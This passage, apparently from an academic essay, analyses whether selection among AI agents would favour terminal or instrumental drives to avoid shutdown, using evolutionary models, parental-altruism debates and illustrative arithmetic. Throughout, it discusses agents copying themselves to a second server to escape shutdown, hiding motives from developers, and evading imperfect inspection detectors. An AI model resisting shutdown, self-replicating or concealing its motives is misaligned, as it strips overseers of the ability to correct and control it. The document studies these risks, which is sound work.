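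A figure caption reproduced in the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* gives a reason to be less reassured by domestication than Boudry and Friederich are. Animal and plant breeders selected for traits that didn't affect their ability to control reproduction, but developers will likely select AI for cognitive capacity, which may erode control. Boudry answered that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. That is a fair answer to the claim that any increase in ability brings a wish to escape, but a chess program can't reach a second server or read a message about a shutdown, so its good behavior reveals little about agents that can.

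Another disagreement is over what happens when many people do the selecting. Müller and colleagues argue that openly released models, which users, hobbyists and competitors can copy and modify cheaply, create a situation more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, even if the many breeders have different tastes, and that medieval crops and most dog breeds came about this way. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), a version of his essay published in Quillette in May, frames the general point in terms of selection pressures and who controls reproduction.

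For the two survival drives, the more useful part of this exchange is the observation by Müller and colleagues that selection acts at several stages. A company may select for docility, and a platform that later distributes the agents may select for engagement. If an agent has to pass each stage to be copied, the fitness ratios multiply:

$$1 + s = (1 + s_1)(1 + s_2)(1 + s_3)$$

Suppose the company's tests favor neither drive, the platform favors terminal agents by 1%, and customers then favor instrumental agents by 2%. The product is 1 × 1.01 × 0.98 = 0.9898, so s is about −0.01. A company that found no difference in its own tests would be wrong to conclude that the whole process was neutral.

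Boudry condensed his objections into a comment in PNAS, and the reply appeared on 2 July 2026. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit prompting and copied themselves without authorization by exploiting weaknesses in host machines. They say this is not yet a consequence of evolution but makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible. The experiments are relevant to whether open selection could begin, but they don't show whether terminal or instrumental survival drives would do better under it.

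### What behavior reveals to a selector

Müller and colleagues also argue in the reply that even human-controlled breeding can go wrong, because the evaluation of increasingly complex AI systems will "inevitably be 'phenotypic'", meaning based on observable characteristics, as when a farmer judges a cow by its milk. They say this limits how well anyone can test for rare catastrophic failures.

If they are right, a human selector usually has access to a motive only through the situations in the test. Suppose that the terminal and the instrumental agent differ in one task in 10,000, when a colleague has already finished the accounts and a second server happens to be within reach. A developer who tries each agent on 1,000 randomly chosen tasks has a chance of

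$$0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

of never presenting that situation. The agents then get the same score, and the developer has no reason to prefer either. If their copies later carry out a million tasks, the situation comes up about 100 times. (All these numbers are illustrative.) *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* has the same concern about training, where identical behavior can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment depending on the motive. It also names a limit of the behavioral selection model itself, which leaves out how an AI's motives might change as it reflects on them. Such a change would alter the mix of drives in a population without any selection.

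In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts the claim about phenotypic evaluation but replies that all domestication worked this way until recently, since breeders selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing the underlying genetics. This is true, and it shows that breeders can get docile behavior without understanding what produces it. But a breeder who keeps only docile dogs doesn't find out why they are docile, and if two temperaments both produce a docile dog, the breeder keeps both. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention potato varieties that turned poisonous when a dormant gene became active again.

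Dogs also can't work out what the breeder is looking for, but an AI agent might. Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that a selfish agent would then hide its motives to avoid removal. They reply that this may be circular, because the agent must already be selfish to have a reason to hide. The reply has some force against someone trying to explain where selfishness comes from, but it doesn't apply when the population already includes an agent with a terminal survival drive and the only question is whether selection removes it.

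If the instrumental agent wants the accounts finished and expects the developer to delete any agent that admits to resisting shutdown, it should hide its plans, just as the terminal agent does. This screening removes careless or candid agents, and it separates the two drives only if one of them makes agents better at concealment.

Human selectors can miss differences that open selection responds to. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that man can act only on "external and visible characters", while nature can act on every internal organ. An evaluator who looks only at finished accounts will miss a small difference in how much computing two agents use. In open selection, where agents compete for computing time, that difference could affect how many copies each leaves. But a customer may reject an agent just for saying that it values its own life, while selection in Tierra could respond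 to such a statement only if it affected memory or processing time. Because the two kinds of selection respond to different things, an advantage under one can be a disadvantage under the other.

### Gradient-based training

Developers produce modern AI models mainly by changing a network's weights in many small steps, rather than by copying and deleting finished agents. At each step, the training program calculates a *gradient*, which measures how much a slight change in each weight would raise or lower the network's error. It then moves all the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error.

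*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls gradient training "developmental optimisation" and distinguishes it from selection in a population. On this view, selection acts on whole trained models and their lineages, which developers copy, modify, deploy or abandon. The distinction matters because selection on behavior can only keep or drop an agent as it is, while a gradient step changes its weights. Two networks that behave identically but have different weights can therefore behave differently after the same training step.

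A network with only two weights is enough to show this. It multiplies its input x by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, so its output is $w_1 w_2 x$. Network A has weights 1 and 1, and network B has weights 2 and 0.5. Both return exactly their input, whatever it is. Now train both on one example, with input 1 and desired output 2, using the error

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 w_2 x - 2)^2$$

The gradient for $w_1$ is $(w_1 w_2 x - 2)\,w_2 x$, and for $w_2$ it is $(w_1 w_2 x - 2)\,w_1 x$. How much each weight changes depends on the size of the other weight, which the outputs don't reveal. With a step size of 0.1:

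| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before the step | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0.5 |
| Output before the step | 1 | 1 |
| Weights after the step | 1.1 and 1.1 | 2.05 and 0.7 |
| Output after the step | 1.21 | 1.435 |

Training could make the two agents diverge in a similar way. In the terminal agent's network, a short route might lead from the shutdown message to the decision to copy itself, while the instrumental agent's route runs through a representation of the unfinished accounts. If training rewards the decision, it may strengthen different weights in each. The terminal agent might then avoid shutdown in more situations, and the instrumental agent might become more attached to finishing its task. This is speculation about networks nobody has built, and the calculation above gives no reason to expect training to favor either drive in general. Networks A and B diverge even though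 they have no motives, and two terminal agents with different weights could diverge in the same way.

The equivalence argument carries over in part. The error depends only on outputs, so two networks with the same outputs on the training examples always have the same error, even if their motives differ. If both networks already give exactly the desired outputs, the error in this example is zero, both gradients are zero, and neither network changes. But developers often add *weight decay*, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which can change a network even when its outputs are perfect. That sum is 2 for network A and 4.25 for network B, and training with the penalty tends to move network B toward more equal weights. If one drive needed larger weights than the other, weight decay could work against it even if both produced the same behavior.

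Developers also select on behavior when they compare finished models and keep the one with the best test scores. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler as saying that selection in machine learning operates on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems facing survival pressures. Boudry infers that nothing about a deployed language model's future propagation depends on how successfully it deceives anyone. This seems too strong, and it is hard to reconcile with his earlier point that companies respond to apparent deception by retraining models and selecting against it in later releases. Those responses affect the model's successors, even though the running process may have nothing to gain or lose.

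New models don't always inherit from earlier ones as exactly as they would if developers copied the weights. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* counts *distillation*, in which developers train a new network to imitate the outputs of an older one, as a form of reproduction. Distillation passes on behavior most directly, so a developer might distill a terminal agent and get an instrumental one that gives the same answers in every example used. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes Darwinian evolution, which selects among existing variants, from Lamarckian evolution, in which later models inherit what earlier ones learned; real AI development mixes the two.

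### When others can see the motive

So far, the agent's motive has affected copying only through the agent's own behavior. If others know the motive, it can also affect copying through what they do.

Economists study this with models in which people's preferences determine how they play a game, and the game's material payoffs determine how many descendants they leave. In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya modeled individuals matched at random to play a two-person game, and varied how likely each was to observe the other's preferences. When nobody can observe preferences, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, meaning that neither player could gain fitness by changing only their own action. When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give both players higher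 fitness if both adopted it. Visible preferences matter in themselves because opponents choose their actions in response to them.

A small deterrence example shows how this could apply to survival drives. All its numbers are illustrative. The population has 1,000 agents, of which 800 are terminal and 200 instrumental, and each again survives the ordinary shutdown threat with probability 0.9. In each round, one agent in 100 has finished its accounts, has no other work, and meets a rival agent from outside that could take over its server. The rival wants as many copies of itself as possible:

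- If it leaves the agent alone, the rival keeps one copy.
- If it attacks and the agent gives way, the rival gets two copies and the agent is gone.
- If it attacks and the agent fights, each has an even chance of ending up with one copy or none.

An instrumental agent with no work left gives way. A terminal agent fights, because an even chance of surviving is better than none.

Suppose first that rivals can't tell the agents apart but know the proportions. Attacking then yields on average

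$$0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.8$$

copies, which is less than the one copy a rival gets by holding back. Rivals attack nobody, both kinds of agent survive equally often, and s is zero. Now let the rivals see each agent's motive. They attack the idle instrumental agents, for two copies each, and still leave the terminal agents alone. This cuts an instrumental agent's chance of getting through the round by 1%, so s is about 0.01, as it was when only instrumental agents accepted fatal offers.

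The terminal agents gain this advantage without ever fighting, because no rival attacks them, and a log of their actions would look the same as before. Fitness here depends partly on what rivals believe the agent would do. This contradicts premise 1 of the equivalence argument, which is that fitness depends only on the agent's own behavior and the resources it uses.

The share of terminal agents also matters in this example. If it were below two thirds, rivals that couldn't see motives would attack every idle agent. Terminal agents would then survive more often because they fight, with an s of about 0.005, and making their motives visible would roughly double s.

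The rivals also need evidence they can trust. If an instrumental agent loses nothing by claiming to value its existence as an end in itself, it has good reason to make the claim, and rivals have good reason to ignore it. An instrumental agent that expects new work tomorrow and wants to survive to do it could also commit in advance to fighting every attack. It would then deter rivals as well as a terminal agent would, provided they could see the commitment.

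Selectors who can see agents' motives may just as easily select against those with a terminal survival drive. The managers in the accounts example may prefer software that stops when the work is done. If they learn that an agent wants to keep running regardless, they may replace it before it has ever resisted shutdown.

### When developers look inside

A developer who examines an agent's internal states and deletes it for what they reveal is no longer selecting on behavior alone. The method doesn't have to be good to have an effect. Suppose, again for illustration, that a detector meant to find terminal drives flags 6% of terminal agents and wrongly flags 5% of instrumental ones. The developer deletes every flagged agent and treats the rest alike. Then

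$$s = \frac{0.94}{0.95} - 1 \approx -0.01$$

A flag from the detector is weak evidence about a single agent, raising a 50% prior probability that its survival drive is terminal to only about 55%. But in a population of 1,000, a selective disadvantage of 0.01 is large enough for selection to outweigh random drift, so agents with terminal drives would tend to disappear if the detector kept working equally well.

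Inspection might not keep terminal agents rare. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Müller and colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select most strongly for traits that escape the control, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose the detector's 6% flag rate for terminal agents is an average over two equally common forms of terminal drive, one flagged 10% of the time and the other 2%. Agents with the second form survive inspection with probability 0.98, compared with 0.95 for instrumental agents, which gives them a selection coefficient of about +0.03. Inspection at first makes terminal agents rarer overall, but if nobody improves the detector, the form it flags less often is likely to take over the population.

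## Reliability when there is little time to reason

Two agents are behaviorally equivalent only if they act at the same speed as well as in the same way. The instrumental agent has to infer "I must keep running" from "the accounts must be finished" before it has a reason to avoid a shutdown. This inference takes time and can go wrong, and the terminal agent doesn't need it. If the inference makes the instrumental agent even slightly worse at surviving threats, premise 2 of the equivalence argument fails and selection favors the terminal agent.

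Philosophers have argued over reasoning of this kind since the 1990s, in a debate about why parents look after their children.

### Two ways to build a caring parent

In *Unto others* (1998), Sober and Wilson asked which motives natural selection is likely to have given human parents. Parents who neglect their children risk having no grandchildren, so selection should have produced some dependable motive for care. One possibility is an altruistic parent, who wants the child to do well as an end in itself. Another is a hedonistic parent, who ultimately wants only pleasure and the absence of pain, but who feels good when the child does well and bad when it does badly. A parent could also have both motives.

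Sober and Wilson compare these designs on three criteria:

- *Availability.* Selection can spread a trait only if some ancestors already had it.
- *Reliability.* The motive has to produce care when the child needs it.
- *Energetic efficiency.* Building and running a psychological mechanism uses resources that the organism could spend on something else.

They see no reason to think that altruism was less available than hedonism or used more energy, so their argument depends on reliability.

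Stich works out in more detail what each design requires. He describes two kinds of hedonist. One helps her child because she believes she will feel bad later if she doesn't. The other already feels bad because her child needs help, and she believes helping will end the feeling.

| What has to happen | Altruist | Hedonist avoiding future pain | Hedonist ending current pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent notices that the child needs help | Yes | Yes | Yes |
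| Parent feels bad about it | No | No | Yes |
| Parent recognizes the feeling and its cause | No | No | Yes |
| Parent believes that helping will prevent or end the bad feeling | No | Yes | Yes |
| Parent works out how to help | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hedonist's motivational system has every part the altruist's has, plus at least one more that could fail. Sober and Wilson give four arguments that this makes hedonism less reliable than altruism, and Stich thinks only one of them has much force.

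Two of the weaker arguments concern feelings. One is that a parent might see that her child is in trouble and feel nothing. The other is that her feelings might be too weak, since the pleasure of seeing a child thrive must outweigh the pleasure of eating chocolate ice cream. Stich replies that selection has solved both problems elsewhere. People feel fear when they believe they are in danger, though in principle an ultimate desire to protect themselves at such times could replace it. A tiger on the path also produces far more fear than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. Stich adds a point from the philosopher Edouard Machery, that the strength of an altruist's desires needs tuning too, because altruists have many ultimate desires and the one for the child's welfare has to outweigh the others most of the time.

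Another argument is that two motives are more reliable than one. If each motive alone led a parent to help on 90% of occasions, and the two failed independently, at least one would work on 99% of occasions. The gain is smaller if they tend to fail together, and there is none if every failure has a shared cause, such as the parent not hearing the child cry. Stich accepts that backups improve reliability but says that they nearly always have disadvantages too. Humans have no spare heart or liver, so selection doesn't add a backup every time one would help. Sober and Wilson would have to show that the benefits of a second motive for parental care outweighed its disadvantages.

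The argument Stich takes seriously is that evidence can undermine a hedonistic parent's reason to care for her child. Suppose she looks after the child and feels no better for it. If she can learn from experience, she may stop believing that care brings relief, and then she loses her reason to give it. An unreliable link between belief and feeling would be less serious, because a parent who occasionally feels no distress still helps most of the time. Once she has lost the belief that care brings relief, she helps only by accident. An altruistic parent's desire to help doesn't depend on any belief about her own feelings, so this kind of disappointment can't weaken it.

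### Beliefs that evidence cannot remove

Stich replies that the link could be a *sub-doxastic state*, his term for a belief-like state that barely responds to evidence, rather than an ordinary belief. The rules of grammar mentioned earlier are one example. Another comes from the psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke, who propose that young children have innate "core beliefs" about how physical objects behave. Many people later learn theories that contradict these beliefs, but if Carey and Spelke are right, the core beliefs survive unchanged and still affect how people perform in experiments.

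States like these can still combine with desires to produce new desires. If one of them is "if I don't help my child, I will feel bad", the hedonist's desire to help is still instrumental but as dependable as the altruist's. This state doesn't have to be true. Sober and Wilson wrote that an instrumental desire would survive disappointment only if the organism were "trapped by an unalterable illusion". Stich answers that some illusions increase fitness, and that selection seems to have used hard-to-dislodge states in several other domains, so it may have done the same for parental care.

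He concludes only that the evolutionary argument leaves open the possibility that parents are hedonists. That seems right, but the reply also creates a problem for the hedonist. If misleading evidence can't remove a link, good evidence can't remove it either. The hedonist becomes as reliable as the altruist by becoming just as unresponsive to facts about her own feelings, and the two parents then behave alike in the cases that were supposed to distinguish them.

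### A recipe for turning altruists into hedonists

Harman (2000) raised a different objection in *Can evolutionary theory provide evidence against psychological hedonism?* Sober and Wilson also claim that neither psychological experiments nor philosophical arguments can refute hedonism. According to Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, their reason is that whenever someone seems to act altruistically, a skeptic can invent an "internal reward", some psychological benefit the person gets from helping.

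Harman points out that a series of examples can't show that a hedonistic explanation will always be available. For that, Sober and Wilson would need a general recipe for converting any account of a person's motives into a hedonistic one. But the recipe would also convert an altruistic parent into a hedonistic parent who gives the same care, and selection would not favor the altruist over the hedonist. Strengthening their case that psychology can't rule out hedonism therefore weakens their case that evolution can. In a related objection, Rosas (2002) argues in *Psychological and Evolutionary Evidence for Altruism* that Sober and Wilson are confused to defend the reliability argument while rejecting the experiments in social psychology, because both depend on the same everyday assumptions about how beliefs and desires lead to action.

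Sober and Wilson could avoid this problem by claiming only that some hedonistic account fits every experiment psychologists have run so far. A parent whose care depends on a belief about her own feelings might pass all those experiments and still stop caring in circumstances that were common in the evolutionary past but that no psychologist has recreated. The reliability argument would then remain viable, but a future experiment could refute hedonism after all.

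Despite these objections, the direct motive is more reliable if the instrumental motive depends on an ordinary belief, or on reasoning that has to be repeated each time. If the instrumental motive depends on something as stable as the direct motive itself, neither is more reliable. General facts about evolution don't settle which design humans have, and an AI agent could have either.

### From parental care to survival

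The instrumental agent corresponds to the hedonistic parent, because its motive to survive depends on a link to something else it wants. The terminal agent corresponds to the parent with both motives. It values existing, and it can also see that existing helps it finish the accounts. (A desire for one's own survival is hardly altruistic, but the argument depends only on how many links lie between the motive and the action.)

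The comparison is imperfect, partly because the instrumental agent's belief is much more secure than the parent's. "If I am not running, I can't finish the accounts" is close to a truism, and it fails mainly when somebody else can do the work. The parent's belief is about how she will feel, and experience can contradict it day after day.

The hedonist's ultimate goal, comfort, also improves fitness only through the care it produces. But operators may copy agents precisely because they finish accounts, so an agent that cares only about the accounts may be copied when an agent preoccupied with its own safety isn't. This advantage could offset some loss of reliability.

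Evolution also depended on suitable mutations arising, whereas a developer can add a sentence about shutdowns to an agent's instructions in a minute. An agent that keeps notes can add such a sentence itself.

With these differences in mind, it helps to separate three ways in which an agent might fail to avoid a shutdown:

- It doesn't notice the threat.
- It notices but doesn't work out that being shut down would defeat its goal.
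- It works this out too late to act.

Failing to notice the threat doesn't distinguish the agents, because both have to read the operator's message. The other two failures affect only the instrumental agent, because only its motive depends on the link between shutdown and the goal.

However, the terminal agent also has to reason. It has to understand that the message means the end of its existence and find a second server, just as the altruistic parent has to work out how to help. The only step it skips is connecting the shutdown with the unfinished accounts. Suppose each agent needs 1 second to read the message, 20 seconds to find a server and 60 seconds to copy itself, and the instrumental agent needs 2 more seconds for the extra step. The terminal agent then needs 81 seconds and the instrumental agent 83, so they behave differently only when the warning is at least 81 seconds but less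 than 83.

### When threats come too fast

How much this matters depends on how often threats arrive with that sort of timing. Suppose that 5% of threats in the illustrative population come too fast for the instrumental agent to finish its reasoning, though the terminal agent still has time to act. In those cases the instrumental agent's chance of survival falls from the usual 0.9 to 0.5, and not to zero, because operators cancel some shutdowns and others fail. Its overall chance of survival is

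$$0.95 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.88$$

compared with 0.90 for the terminal agent. All survivors have the same chance of filling the empty places, so the ratio of the two agents' fitnesses equals the ratio of their survival chances:

$$s = \frac{0.90}{0.88} - 1 \approx 0.023$$

If the population starts with 500 agents of each kind, an average of 450 terminal and 440 instrumental agents survive the first round. That difference of ten agents would be easy to attribute to chance, but the ratio of terminal to instrumental agents grows by about 2.3% per round on average, so terminal agents would make up 90% of the population after about 100 rounds and 99% after about 200. A single new terminal agent among 999 instrumental ones would have a chance of about 0.18 of eventually taking over the population, compared with 0.001 if the agents were equally fit.

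The result depends mostly on the 5% figure. The table varies the share of threats that are too fast only for the instrumental agent and keeps the other numbers fixed. All its values are illustrative.

| Share of threats too fast for the instrumental agent alone | Instrumental agent's chance of survival | s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,800 | 0.8998 | about 0.00025 |
| 1% | 0.896 | about 0.0045 |
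| 5% | 0.88 | about 0.023 |
| 20% | 0.82 | about 0.098 |

If warnings ranged evenly from zero to an hour, the 2-second difference would produce an advantage of 1 in 1,800. With an advantage that small, chance would matter at least as much as selection in a population of 1,000. For the advantage to reach 5% with the same spread of warnings, the instrumental agent would need about 3 minutes to see why the shutdown mattered. Such a delay is hard to believe when the agent has half-finished accounts, because the connection is obvious. It is easier to believe for an agent with a complicated goal, which might have to check whether other agents can take over its part of the work.

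The same arithmetic applies when the agent has plenty of time but reasons badly. Suppose that in 5% of cases it wrongly concludes that a colleague will finish the accounts, stays where it is, and survives half of those cases. Its chance of surviving the round is again 0.88. If a colleague really will finish the accounts, the agent makes no mistake by letting the shutdown go ahead. But the process still deletes it, so good reasoning about the task can lower fitness just as much as bad reasoning.

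### A stored rule

The instrumental agent could work out before any threat arrives that nearly every job it gets requires it to keep running, and write "avoid shutdown" in its notes. This is a *stored rule*, a conclusion that the agent keeps and applies without deriving it again. When the message arrives, the agent applies the rule and immediately starts looking for a second server. If consulting the rule takes no noticeable time, the instrumental agent needs 81 seconds, like the terminal agent. Its chance of surviving a fast threat rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its overall chance returns to 0.90, and s is zero.

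A rule might not cover every threat. Let c be the share of fast threats that the agent recognizes as falling under its rule. Then

$$s = \frac{0.90}{0.88 + 0.02c} - 1$$

In the illustrative population this gives:

| Share of fast threats the rule covers (c) | s |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.023 |
| 50% | about 0.011 |
| 90% | about 0.002 |
| 100% | 0 |

If an instrumental agent has a rule to copy itself whenever a message announces a shutdown, the rule doesn't cover a notice that the agent's access to the machine is about to expire. A terminal agent may also miss this unfamiliar threat, because it has to recognize that losing access would end its existence. The terminal agent keeps its advantage in reliability only if the instrumental agent's rule is narrower than the terminal agent's drive. If the rule is as general as "keep running", both agents have to work out whether a new threat would stop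 them from running.

The stored rule plays the same role in the instrumental agent as the immovable belief did in the hedonistic parent. It also resembles the method in Harman's objection. If we replace the value that any terminal agent places on existing with an equally broad rule, we get an instrumental agent that reacts to threats in the same way.

Following a survival rule can be a mistake when shutdown wouldn't harm the task, but a software agent can often act on the rule first and reconsider later. The instrumental agent could copy itself to the second server, check whether anyone still needs it to work on the accounts, and end the copy if nobody does. The terminal agent would keep its copy running. So the rule can make the two agents act alike when they are in danger, even though they still act differently once they have time to reconsider.

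An agent that follows a rule for long enough may lose track of the reason for it. Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, imagines a teenager, Tom, who runs every day because he believes it will get him onto the US Olympic team. Tom later realizes he will never be fast enough, but he still wants to run every day, and he doesn't think running serves any other purpose. Stich says that Tom's desire has become ultimate. Stich expects such cases to be common, because a mind would otherwise have to remember which belief led to each desire and delete the desire whenever the belief changed.

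By this standard, the agent has acquired a terminal survival drive if its rule persists after it stops believing that running serves the task, and nothing else it wants depends on its survival. Stich notes that a critic might instead call a desire instrumental forever if means-end reasoning first produced it. But what Tom does tomorrow depends on whether he would stop running if he saw no point in it, not on how his desire began. Whether a desire still depends on a belief about what it achieves is therefore the more useful test for predicting how an agent will behave.

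A drive's origin is a poor guide to its type for another reason too. *Two types of psychological hedonism* (2016) distinguishes the claim that people ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain from the claim that these feelings strengthen people's ultimate desires, whatever those desires are about. A person could want a child's welfare as an end because caring had felt good in the past. Similarly, training might strengthen an agent's tendency to avoid shutdown because surviving agents finished more accounts and earned more reward. That history alone wouldn't make the drive instrumental, since the agent might want to survive either as an end or because survival lets it earn reward.

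Terminal agents could become common even if selection does not favor a terminal drive over a stored rule. Suppose every agent in the illustrative population is instrumental and has no rule. A single new terminal agent would have an advantage of 0.023, and so would a single new instrumental agent with a complete rule, because both act in time. Once either type has spread, the other has no advantage when it arises. Which one becomes common therefore depends largely on which arises more often or earlier.

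### Values attached to steps along the way

Reasoning can also fail for lack of information, however much time there is. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people want food or sex for their own sake, instead of wanting only descendants and treating everything else as a means, if only successful descendants count in evolution. They answer that an agent who understood the world perfectly would do best by valuing only descendants, but people don't understand it that well.

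In their model, an agent either accepts or rejects an option, such as a chance to eat. If it accepts, it succeeds with probability p, and if it rejects, with probability q. Success here means surviving long enough to reproduce. Let Δ be the true difference p − q, and let δ be the agent's estimate of it from imperfect signals. The agent places a value of 1 on success and a value of y on the act of accepting, so it accepts whenever

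$$y + \delta > 0$$

Selection favors the y that produces the most successes. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that this y satisfies

$$E[\Delta \mid \delta = -y] = 0$$

Caring only about the outcome (y = 0) is best only if the two options are in fact equally good, on average, when the agent judges them to be equal.

In one of their examples, p is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the agent observes it exactly. The value of q is always one third, but the agent doesn't know this, and its signal about q is a random number between 0 and 1. When an agent with y = 0 is undecided, p averages one half, which is better than one third, so the agent rejects too often. The best correction is y = 1/3. This raises the average chance of success from 0.50 to about 0.525, compared with about 0.556 for an agent that knew q.

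The size of the correction depends on the agent's error, not on how important the action is. Someone who likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it needs no separate desire for courtship. Similarly, survival may matter enormously to an agent's fitness, but that is no reason to expect a terminal survival drive if the agent already understands why survival matters.

The model applies to a shutdown if entry into the next round counts as success. The agent can resist, or it can comply, in which case the operators may restart it from a saved copy. Suppose it puts the chance of a restart at 60% when the true figure is 50%, and judges its chances under resistance correctly. When the two options look equally good to it, resisting is actually 10 percentage points better, so selection favors an agent that places an extra value of 0.1 on resisting. If it underestimates the chance of a restart by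 the same amount, the best value is −0.1, a mild reluctance to resist. Selection can therefore favor a bias in either direction when the agent's information is poor. This also applies to the terminal agent, which has to estimate whether resisting will help it survive.

The push could come from a biased belief instead of a value. The agent's choice depends only on the sum of y and δ, so an agent that has no special liking for resistance but overestimates its benefit by 0.1 makes the same choices. Samuelson and Swinkels exclude this solution by assuming that the agent must interpret all its signals with one general rule. The assumption is reasonable for animals, because small mutations can make carrots taste slightly better, but giving a brain built-in knowledge of vitamin A would take far more. It is weaker for software, since developers can tell an agent how often they restart their machines.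 A terminal drive, a biased belief and a stored rule are therefore alternative ways to correct the same mistake.

Samuelson and Swinkels also expect the push to vary with the situation, because an agent's judgment is better in some situations than in others. In another of their examples, an option has the same average value in two situations, but its value varies more in one. In both, the agent sees the option's value exactly and again has only a random signal about the alternative. Where the value varies widely, a low value is good evidence that the option is a bad idea, and the best y is only 1/8. Where the value varies little, a low value is weaker evidence, and the best y is 3/8. A survival drive shaped in this way would also vary with the situation, so an agent might resist strongly when a shutdown message arrives but show little interest in its own survival when it plans next month's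 work.

Samuelson and Swinkels apply the same approach to fear. Many people fear snakes even after hearing that a particular snake is harmless, but few people fear mushrooms. Suppose that each walk through a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise harmless, while eating a poisonous mushroom carries a 2 in 1,000 chance of death and otherwise makes the eater very ill. Eating one mushroom is twice as likely to be fatal as taking one walk. But someone who survives a mushroom has been sick and stops eating them, while the walker gets no warning and keeps going. After 1,000 walks, the walker has about a 63% chance of being dead. A fear that persists despite reassuring information can therefore be useful. They cite the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux for a similar point about automatic responses such as freezing, which have a long record of success that a newly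 reasoned response lacks.

Permanent deletion is like the snakebite, because an agent that wrongly ignores a threat doesn't survive to learn from the mistake. But the agent's copies can learn more from its deletion than other walkers can from a walker's death. If operators keep the deleted agent's logs, the remaining copies can read them and add a rule to their notes before the next round. The more reliably this happens, the less a population of agents needs a built-in fear of shutdown.

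## The computing cost of working out why to survive

An instrumental agent that always reasons correctly and in time still uses computation to infer from the unfinished accounts that it needs to keep running. The terminal agent skips that step, so if the agents are otherwise the same, it gets the same result with slightly less computation. Premise 2 of the equivalence argument is then false, because it requires the agents to use equal resources as well as behave the same way.

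Most current agents run on language models, which reason by generating text in units called tokens, and each token takes some computing. Suppose the overnight job takes 500,000 tokens and the instrumental agent uses 1,000 of them to work out why the shutdown matters. That reasoning then accounts for 0.2% of the job.

The extra computing needed to work out why to survive affects selection only if it recurs and reduces how often the agent is copied. An agent that works out the value of survival once and remembers it does almost no extra computing per round. If the operator pays for the computing and never compares bills, an agent that uses slightly more computing than necessary leaves as many copies as one that doesn't.

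Finally, the terminal agent must not spend the saving on something else. Both agents have to find a server, but the terminal agent also has questions of its own, such as how much danger the accounts are worth and what to do about threats that arise when it has no work. Let B be the computing an agent could put into copying itself in one round, and let $c_T$ and $c_I$ be what the terminal and instrumental agents spend on their own extra reasoning about survival. If the number of copies is proportional to what remains, then

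$$s = \frac{B - c_T}{B - c_I} - 1$$

As an illustration, if B = 1,000 units, $c_I$ = 2 and $c_T$ = 0, then s is about 0.002. If the terminal agent instead spends 3 units watching for threats that have nothing to do with its job, s is about −0.001 and selection favors the instrumental agent. The definitions of the two drives don't determine whether $c_I$ or $c_T$ is larger.

### Mental effort and the motive to help

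Sober and Wilson considered energetic efficiency when they compared altruistic and hedonistic parents, but they saw no difference in efficiency between the two. The philosopher Armin Schulz has given efficiency much more weight. He first defended Sober and Wilson's overall case in *Sober & Wilson’s evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (2011), arguing that some of Stich's objections rest on a confusion and the rest are too weak to establish everything Stich wanted.

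Schulz's 2013 conference talk *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?* addressed an impasse in the debate over altruism and egoism, which is that egoistic minds can evolve to behave the same way as altruistic ones. One way out is to compare the resources each design needs to run, since these can differ even when the behavior is the same. Schulz (2016), in *Altruism, egoism, or neither*, argued that the psychologies behind helping differ in cognitive efficiency, and that organisms therefore often face pressure to move away from purely egoistic motives. They can do so by adding other motives while keeping the egoistic ones.

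Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, explain when each kind of motive is the better solution. An animal that might help another has to judge, among other things, how closely related they are, whether the other will return the favor, and whether the group punishes freeloaders. A pure egoist works out every such decision from its own interests. Piccinini and Schulz call this the most flexible method but also the most demanding, and they think it is often unworkable.

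| How the animal decides to help | When this works best |
|---|---|
| Automatic response, with no desire involved | One fixed response is good enough |
| Fresh reasoning from self-interest | The return is predictable, as when the other is bound to reciprocate |
| Inborn desire to help | Helping reliably pays and the occasion is easy to recognize, but the right way to help varies |
| Desire to help learned through reward | Whether helping pays differs between generations but is stable within a lifetime |

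A needy child is an example of the third case, and group members who might freeload are an example of the fourth. The learned desire is still ultimate, although the mechanism for learning it evolved to benefit the learner. Piccinini and Schulz also suggest that animals that can internalize their group's norms might need less processing and make fewer errors.

Avoiding shutdown looks like the third case. Survival is useful for nearly every job, and a shutdown message is easy to recognize. There are many possible responses to one, so a fixed reflex would be too rigid. By these criteria, a built-in desire to survive would be better than working out the value of survival each time.

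But a terminal drive probably saves much less computing for survival than for helping. Predicting whether a stranger will return a favor is hard, while the reason to keep running is usually obvious. The main exception is when another agent might take over the work, in which case the instrumental agent will sometimes allow the shutdown. So the terminal agent saves the most computing when the two agents are most likely to behave differently anyway.

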